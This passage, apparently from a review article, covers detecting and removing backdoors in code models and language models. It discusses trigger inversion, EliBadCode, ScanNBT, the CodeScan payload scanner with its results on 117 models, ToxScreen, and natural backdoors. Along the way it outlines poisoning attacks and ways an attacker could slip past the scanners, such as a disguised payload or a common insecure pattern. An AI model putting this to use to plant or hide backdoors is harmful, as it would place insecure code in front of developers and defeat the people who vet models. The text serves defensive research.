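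Selectivity may make a backdoor easier to remove. At a poisoning rate of 2%, two simpler kinds of fine-tuning reduced Jigsaw Puzzle's success from 99% to less than 0.1%, while none of the simpler methods weakened the attack on EMBER. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that family-specific backdoors are more fragile, but at rates of 0.5% and 1%, Jigsaw Puzzle still succeeded at least 70% of the time after either method, and the original attack needed a rate of only 0.1%. The two attacks also involve different kinds of files, so selectivity may not explain the difference.

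### Evidence on newer detectors

The evidence for family-specific triggers comes entirely from Android apps about ten years old. Yang and colleagues chose that period because AndroZoo lacked family names for more recent malware, and Nguyen and colleagues reused the same data. The other defence results in these studies also come from older datasets, mainly EMBER, Drebin and the Contagio PDF collection. Utomo and colleagues used the newer EMBER 2024, but they studied universal triggers.

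Xin and colleagues report that representative defences gave limited protection against their attack on detectors that read raw bytes. They poisoned the new files that companies use to keep their detectors up to date as malware changes. PBP uses the same kind of update to remove a backdoor, so a defender who used poisoned files for the repair could give the attacker another chance to plant one. Nguyen and colleagues leave that case to future work.

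None of these studies tests a malware detector built on a language model. Such a detector might not use a fixed feature list, which both the SHAP-guided attack and Jigsaw Puzzle require, but it would still learn from files and labels that outsiders can influence.

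## Testing a finished code model for a backdoor

People who download a code model usually get the weights but not the training data, so they can't search for poisoned samples. They can only run the model, inspect its weights or train it further. Customers who use a model on another company's server can't see the weights either. A tester in this position could have one of three aims:

| Aim | What the tester learns | Main difficulty with code |
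|---|---|---|
| Recover the trigger | Which input pattern activates the backdoor | There are far too many possible patterns to try |
| Recover the hidden output | What the attacker wanted the model to produce | Programmers can write the same insecure behaviour in many ways |
| Remove the behaviour without knowing either | Nothing about the attack | The tester can't measure whether the removal worked |

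### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion is a search for an input pattern that pushes a model towards one particular output. For a classifier, the tester takes some clean samples x, inserts a candidate trigger s into each and calculates

L(s, y) = average of loss(F(x ⊕ s), y)

where x ⊕ s is the sample with the trigger inserted and y is a possible target label. The tester looks for the s that makes L as small as possible, then repeats the search for every label. If one label is much easier to force than the others, it is probably the attacker's target.

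This is easier with images because pixels are numbers, and the search can adjust each one slightly in whichever direction lowers L. Code consists of separate tokens, and nothing lies halfway between "file" and "path". CodeBERT's vocabulary has 50,265 tokens, so a five-token trigger has 50,265⁵ possibilities, or about 3 × 10²³.

Many of those combinations would also break the program. A variable name can't start with a digit, for example, and an inserted statement has to compile. *Securing Code Understanding* concludes that current gradient-based methods can reliably recover only triggers made of tokens, such as names. The search can't find the formatting trigger in *Poison with Style*, because a preference for one kind of loop or a style of indentation isn't a token it can swap for another.

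### Removing a trigger after finding it

In 2024, *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* introduced EliBadCode, which its developers believed was the first method designed to remove backdoors from code models. The defender needs the model's weights and a few clean samples. The method has five steps:

1. Discard every token that couldn't form part of a valid name in the programming language.
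2. In each clean sample, find a name that has little influence on the model's answer, and put the candidate trigger there. Changing an influential name might flip the answer even without a backdoor.
3. Start with random tokens and replace them repeatedly, using the model's gradients to suggest better ones.
4. Keep the parts of the resulting trigger that produce the effect and drop the rest.
5. Fine-tune the model to stop giving the target when the trigger is present, while keeping its correct answers on clean code.

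On defect detection, this lowered the average success rate of the BADCODE attack from 99.76% to 2.64%, and accuracy fell by 0.01%. The full evaluation covered three attacks, three tasks and three small pre-trained models. The researchers also report success on StarCoder, a larger model. They tested only triggers made of names, not triggers made of dead code.

The method assumes that the attacker has targeted only a minority of the labels, but a defect detector, like a malware classifier, has only two. In the later study of natural backdoors, the same search on an unpoisoned CodeBERT found a trigger that flipped 57% of answers in one direction, while the best trigger in the other direction flipped 18%. A tester who saw that gap might wrongly conclude that someone had planted a backdoor.

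### Searching for the insecure code instead

Trigger inversion is much less useful for models that write code, because the target could be any piece of code rather than one of a short list of labels. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeScan, a scanner that looks for the payload instead of the trigger. It relies on the observation that once a poisoned model has written the first token of its payload, it tends to write the rest, even without the trigger.

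BAIT, an earlier scanner for general language models, uses the same observation. It adds each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts and looks for a token after which the model always continues with the same words. This works badly on code because a poisoned model may write the same insecure operation with different file and variable names, which BAIT can treat as unrelated text. Clean models also continue some tokens the same way regardless of the prompt. After "month", for example, they often list the months of the year.

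CodeScan therefore compares the structure of the code:

1. The tester chooses a kind of vulnerability and collects 20 clean prompts. Each is the beginning of a real file, cut off just before a line where the programmer could make that mistake.
2. CodeScan adds one candidate token to all 20 prompts and has the model continue each for up to 60 tokens.
3. It turns each line of the continuations into a syntax tree and replaces variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders. Lines with the same structure go into the same group.
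4. If one structure dominates, CodeScan moves on to the next line. It stops when the continuations become too varied.
5. For each recurring pattern, it restores the details by majority vote. An argument that switches off a security check can make the difference between safe and unsafe code.
6. A language model, GPT-5-mini in the main tests, judges whether the pattern contains the chosen vulnerability. If it does, CodeScan flags the suspect model. Otherwise it tries the next token.

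A structure dominates if its group has more than five members and is at least twice as large as the next-largest group. Suppose the 20 continuations fall into groups of 14, 3, 2 and 1. The group of 14 meets both conditions, so CodeScan follows its structure to the next line.

With groups of 8, 6, 3, 2 and 1, no structure dominates. CodeScan then calculates the entropy, a measure of how evenly the continuations are spread:

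H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of continuations in group i. Here H is 2.01, and the maximum for five groups is log₂ 5, or 2.32. The result is 87% of the maximum, above the cut-off of 85%, so CodeScan stops following the pattern. Below the cut-off, it would have kept the two largest groups.

The tester only needs to send prompts and read the answers, without access to the weights. The list of tokens can come from a different model.

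### Results on 117 models

Yan and colleagues trained 111 models with about 7 billion parameters each, based on CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2, and poisoned 84 of them. They used COVERT, TrojanPuzzle, the plain attack from Schuster and colleagues, and two versions of CodeBreaker, which disguises its payload. Half of the poisoned models had a backdoor with an explicit trigger, and the rest suggested the payload wherever the surrounding code called for that kind of operation.

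| Vulnerability | Poisoned models flagged | Attacker's code recovered | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 0 of 9 |
| No check on a website's certificate | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 9 |
| Accepting connections from every network | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 1 of 9 |

CodeScan also recovered the payload from all six larger models, which had 14 to 34 billion parameters. Scanning a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model took just under an hour on average. BAIT flagged 70% of the clean models. Adding the same vulnerability check to BAIT removed its false alarms, but BAIT then found only 17–30% of the poisoned models, depending on the vulnerability.

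The detection results are impressive for these attacks. The false alarm rate of 7.4% is less certain. It comes from two alarms in 27 clean models, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. Each scan covers only one kind of vulnerability. If every scan had an independent 7.4% chance of a false alarm, checking clean models for ten kinds would wrongly flag more than half of them.

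One figure in the table also depends on information that a real tester would lack. Even clean models often wrote code that accepts connections from every network, because such code is common in tutorials. The researchers knew that their own payloads looked different from the usual version of this code, so they told GPT-5-mini to ignore that version. CodeScan would probably have flagged many more clean models without this instruction, but an attacker could escape detection under it by choosing the usual version as the payload.

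### What the scan would miss

A tester has to decide in advance which vulnerabilities to look for, so CodeScan would miss a backdoor that produces some other flaw, or one that recommends a particular company's software without introducing a flaw. The researchers drew their prompts from the same collection that supplied the attacks' test files, so the prompts suited the payloads unusually well. They also extended the scan to path traversal and unsafe deserialisation, where it found all six poisoned models, but they tested only the plain attack.

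A well-disguised payload can also fool the language model that judges the code. Yan and colleagues used GPT-5 to write a payload that GPT-5 would not recognise. CodeScan recovered the pattern only after the researchers supplied its first token, and they had to confirm the vulnerability by hand because GPT-5-mini couldn't do so reliably. They count this as a success for CodeScan, but an automatic scan could easily have passed the model as clean.

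Using several payloads gives an attacker only limited protection. When the researchers trained one model on three versions of the same vulnerability, CodeScan found two and missed the third. Finding one is enough to flag the model, and mixing the payloads also weakened the attack. Poisoning fewer samples didn't help in one series of tests on CodeLlama, where every poisoning rate high enough for an effective attack also allowed CodeScan to recover the payload. The researchers again supplied the correct first token, so a full scan might do worse.

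An attacker who controls the whole training process might be harder to catch, because they could train the model to continue the payload's first token safely unless the trigger is present. That would undermine the observation CodeScan depends on. Yan and colleagues found a backdoor they had planted by editing a model's weights, but they didn't test one designed to prevent this kind of recovery.

### Evidence from general language models

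Other recent scanners might eventually help with code, but the evidence for them comes from ordinary text. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their hidden behaviours include answering harmful requests and writing negative comments, but none involves code.

The simplest and most successful search in ToxScreen inserted about 24,000 tokens into prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often the hidden behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests. However, the researchers had added it to the candidates in every test, so the result shows that the ranking can identify a trigger that the tester has already thought of. Gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger. They found other strings that produced the behaviour, but they can also find such strings in models without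 a backdoor.

A model with a planted backdoor may respond to many inputs that the attacker never chose. In one of the ToxScreen models, the trigger was a set of phrases for Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that substitute words could activate planted backdoors. A tester may therefore find a trigger that works but isn't the one the attacker chose.

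Hughes and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors without finding the trigger, by deleting parts of the network. Deleting half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, reduced harmful answers from about 21% to 10% but lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Deleting 90% of the targeted parts raised the success rate of the backdoor that produced negative comments from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while general knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing. Among older code-completion models, a similar method had worked well on GPT-2 but poorly on Pythia, so deletion doesn't look dependable for code either.

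The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) has the suspect model write without a prompt, in the hope that it will reproduce poisoned training text it has memorised. Hughes and colleagues point out that the method assumes one fixed trigger phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a backdoor concerning Harry Potter, and only one of 512 short texts was related to it. Neither criticism comes from a test on code. The scanner might find a trigger that is always the same piece of dead code, but it would probably miss AFRAIDOOR's triggers, which differ in every function.

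### Triggers that nobody planted

All these tests are harder to interpret because models trained on clean data can also have triggers, which come from accidental associations the models learn. *Securing Code Understanding* calls these weaknesses natural backdoors. The research team, which included some of EliBadCode's developers, applied that method's trigger search to normally trained models in 44 combinations of model, task and target.

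They looked for variable and function names that would flip a defect detector's answer, replace a word in a description with its opposite, or reverse a condition in repaired code. They also tried to raise code in search results. For the first three tasks, the success rates in per cent were:

| Task | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 18.1–57.2 | 2.8–9.9 | 62.3–73.8 |
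| Description | 1.3–9.9 | 7.1–22.4 | 1.0–5.2 |
| Repair | 2.2–9.1 | 1.2–6.0 | 1.2–3.9 |

Two larger models, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, gave the opposite word in 3–10% of descriptions. The study calls natural backdoors prevalent, which is true if a 1% success rate counts, but only the three defect detectors had natural triggers that worked more than half the time. Planted triggers worked almost every time on those detectors.

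Even a weak natural trigger can affect individual results. In a search for code that reads credentials from a file, changing the name "path" to "filename" moved an insecure example from sixth place to second. "Filename" is an ordinary name, so a programmer might choose it without thinking about the search engine.

The researchers traced some of these triggers to uneven training data. For each token, they calculated

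z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the share of the token's appearances that occur with the target, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that share across all tokens. They treated a score above 3 as a sign of bias. The score for "filename" was 6.5 when the target was the search word "file". Removing "filename" from a longer trigger weakened it considerably, while removing other tokens usually made little difference.

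This is reasonable evidence that biased data contributes to natural backdoors. Biased data doesn't fully explain them, because the most biased tokens worked only slightly better than random ones as triggers on their own. Changing seven training settings, including the learning rate and batch size, hardly affected the one trigger the researchers tested this way.

Some of the triggers are "natural" only in a loose sense. For example, "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice" made CodeBERT overlook a defect, but a programmer is unlikely to write it. An attacker who used it would be exploiting a weakness the model already had, which is a form of evasion. The researchers argue that natural backdoors differ from evasion because they come from patterns in the training data. That distinction helps explain the weakness, but it matters little to people who use the model to detect defects, because it misses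 the faulty code either way.

### Can removal keep up?

Several defences designed for planted backdoors gave inconsistent results against natural ones. DeCE, which changes training to stop a model relying too heavily on a trigger, raised the attack success rate on CodeBERT's defect detector from 38% to 47%. CodePurify, which cleans suspicious code before the model reads it, lowered CodeBERT's rate to 15% but left UniXcoder's at 29%.

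Unlearning, the final step of EliBadCode, did much better. It reduced the average attack success rate to about 3% in defect detection and less than 4% in the description and repair tasks. However, the researchers measured this with the triggers from their earlier search, and unlearning trains the model on triggers found by a search. They acknowledge that an attacker who discovered a different trigger might still succeed almost as often as before.

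ScanNBT, their successor to EliBadCode, therefore looks for many triggers. When ten attempts in a row bring no improvement, it records the best trigger so far, excludes that trigger's tokens and starts again. On a CodeBERT defect detector, this produced a much more varied set of triggers in about the same time, roughly 15 minutes. ScanNBT gives the defender more triggers to unlearn, but it can't show that none remain. It also searches only for names, as EliBadCode does.

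### Behaviour or intent?

Testing a model can show that a certain input produces a certain output, but not that somebody intended it. A very high success rate makes a planted backdoor more likely, but the success rates of natural and planted triggers overlap. The strongest natural trigger worked 74% of the time on UniXcoder, and several planted backdoors described earlier succeeded less often.

A backdoor may also show in a model's internal representations. In CodeBERT, samples with planted triggers formed separate clusters in the deeper layers, while samples with natural triggers stayed mixed with clean ones. But AFRAIDOOR is designed to keep poisoned samples close to clean code, so the absence of separate clusters doesn't rule out an attack.

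The recovered output can reveal more than the trigger. Clean models also write code that accepts connections from every network, so finding such code in a suspect model's output is almost no evidence of intent. It is much harder to imagine an innocent reason for a model to repeatedly assemble the name of a software library from scrambled fragments, as some of the disguised payloads do. Even then, the output wouldn't show who was responsible, because the person who published the model may have unknowingly collected the poisoned files.

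### What a clean result means

A clean result from CodeScan means that it found no recurring example of the chosen vulnerabilities with the tester's prompts in the time allowed. This result is more reassuring if poisoned models are rare and if most of them use payloads that the scan covers.

Suppose a company scans 1,000 models, of which ten are poisoned, and five of those ten use a payload on the scan's list. If the scan catches all five and has the 7.4% false alarm rate from the study, it would flag about 78 models, only five of them poisoned. The other 922 would pass, including the five with unlisted payloads, so a clean result would reduce the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.5%. Apart from the false alarm rate, these numbers are invented, but they show why the choice of vulnerabilities to scan for can matter more than a perfect detection rate on known attacks.

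The result also applies only to the weights the tester scanned. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, clean fine-tuning made a planted behaviour far more visible than it was just after pre-training. A company that scans a download and then fine-tunes it should scan the finished model as well.
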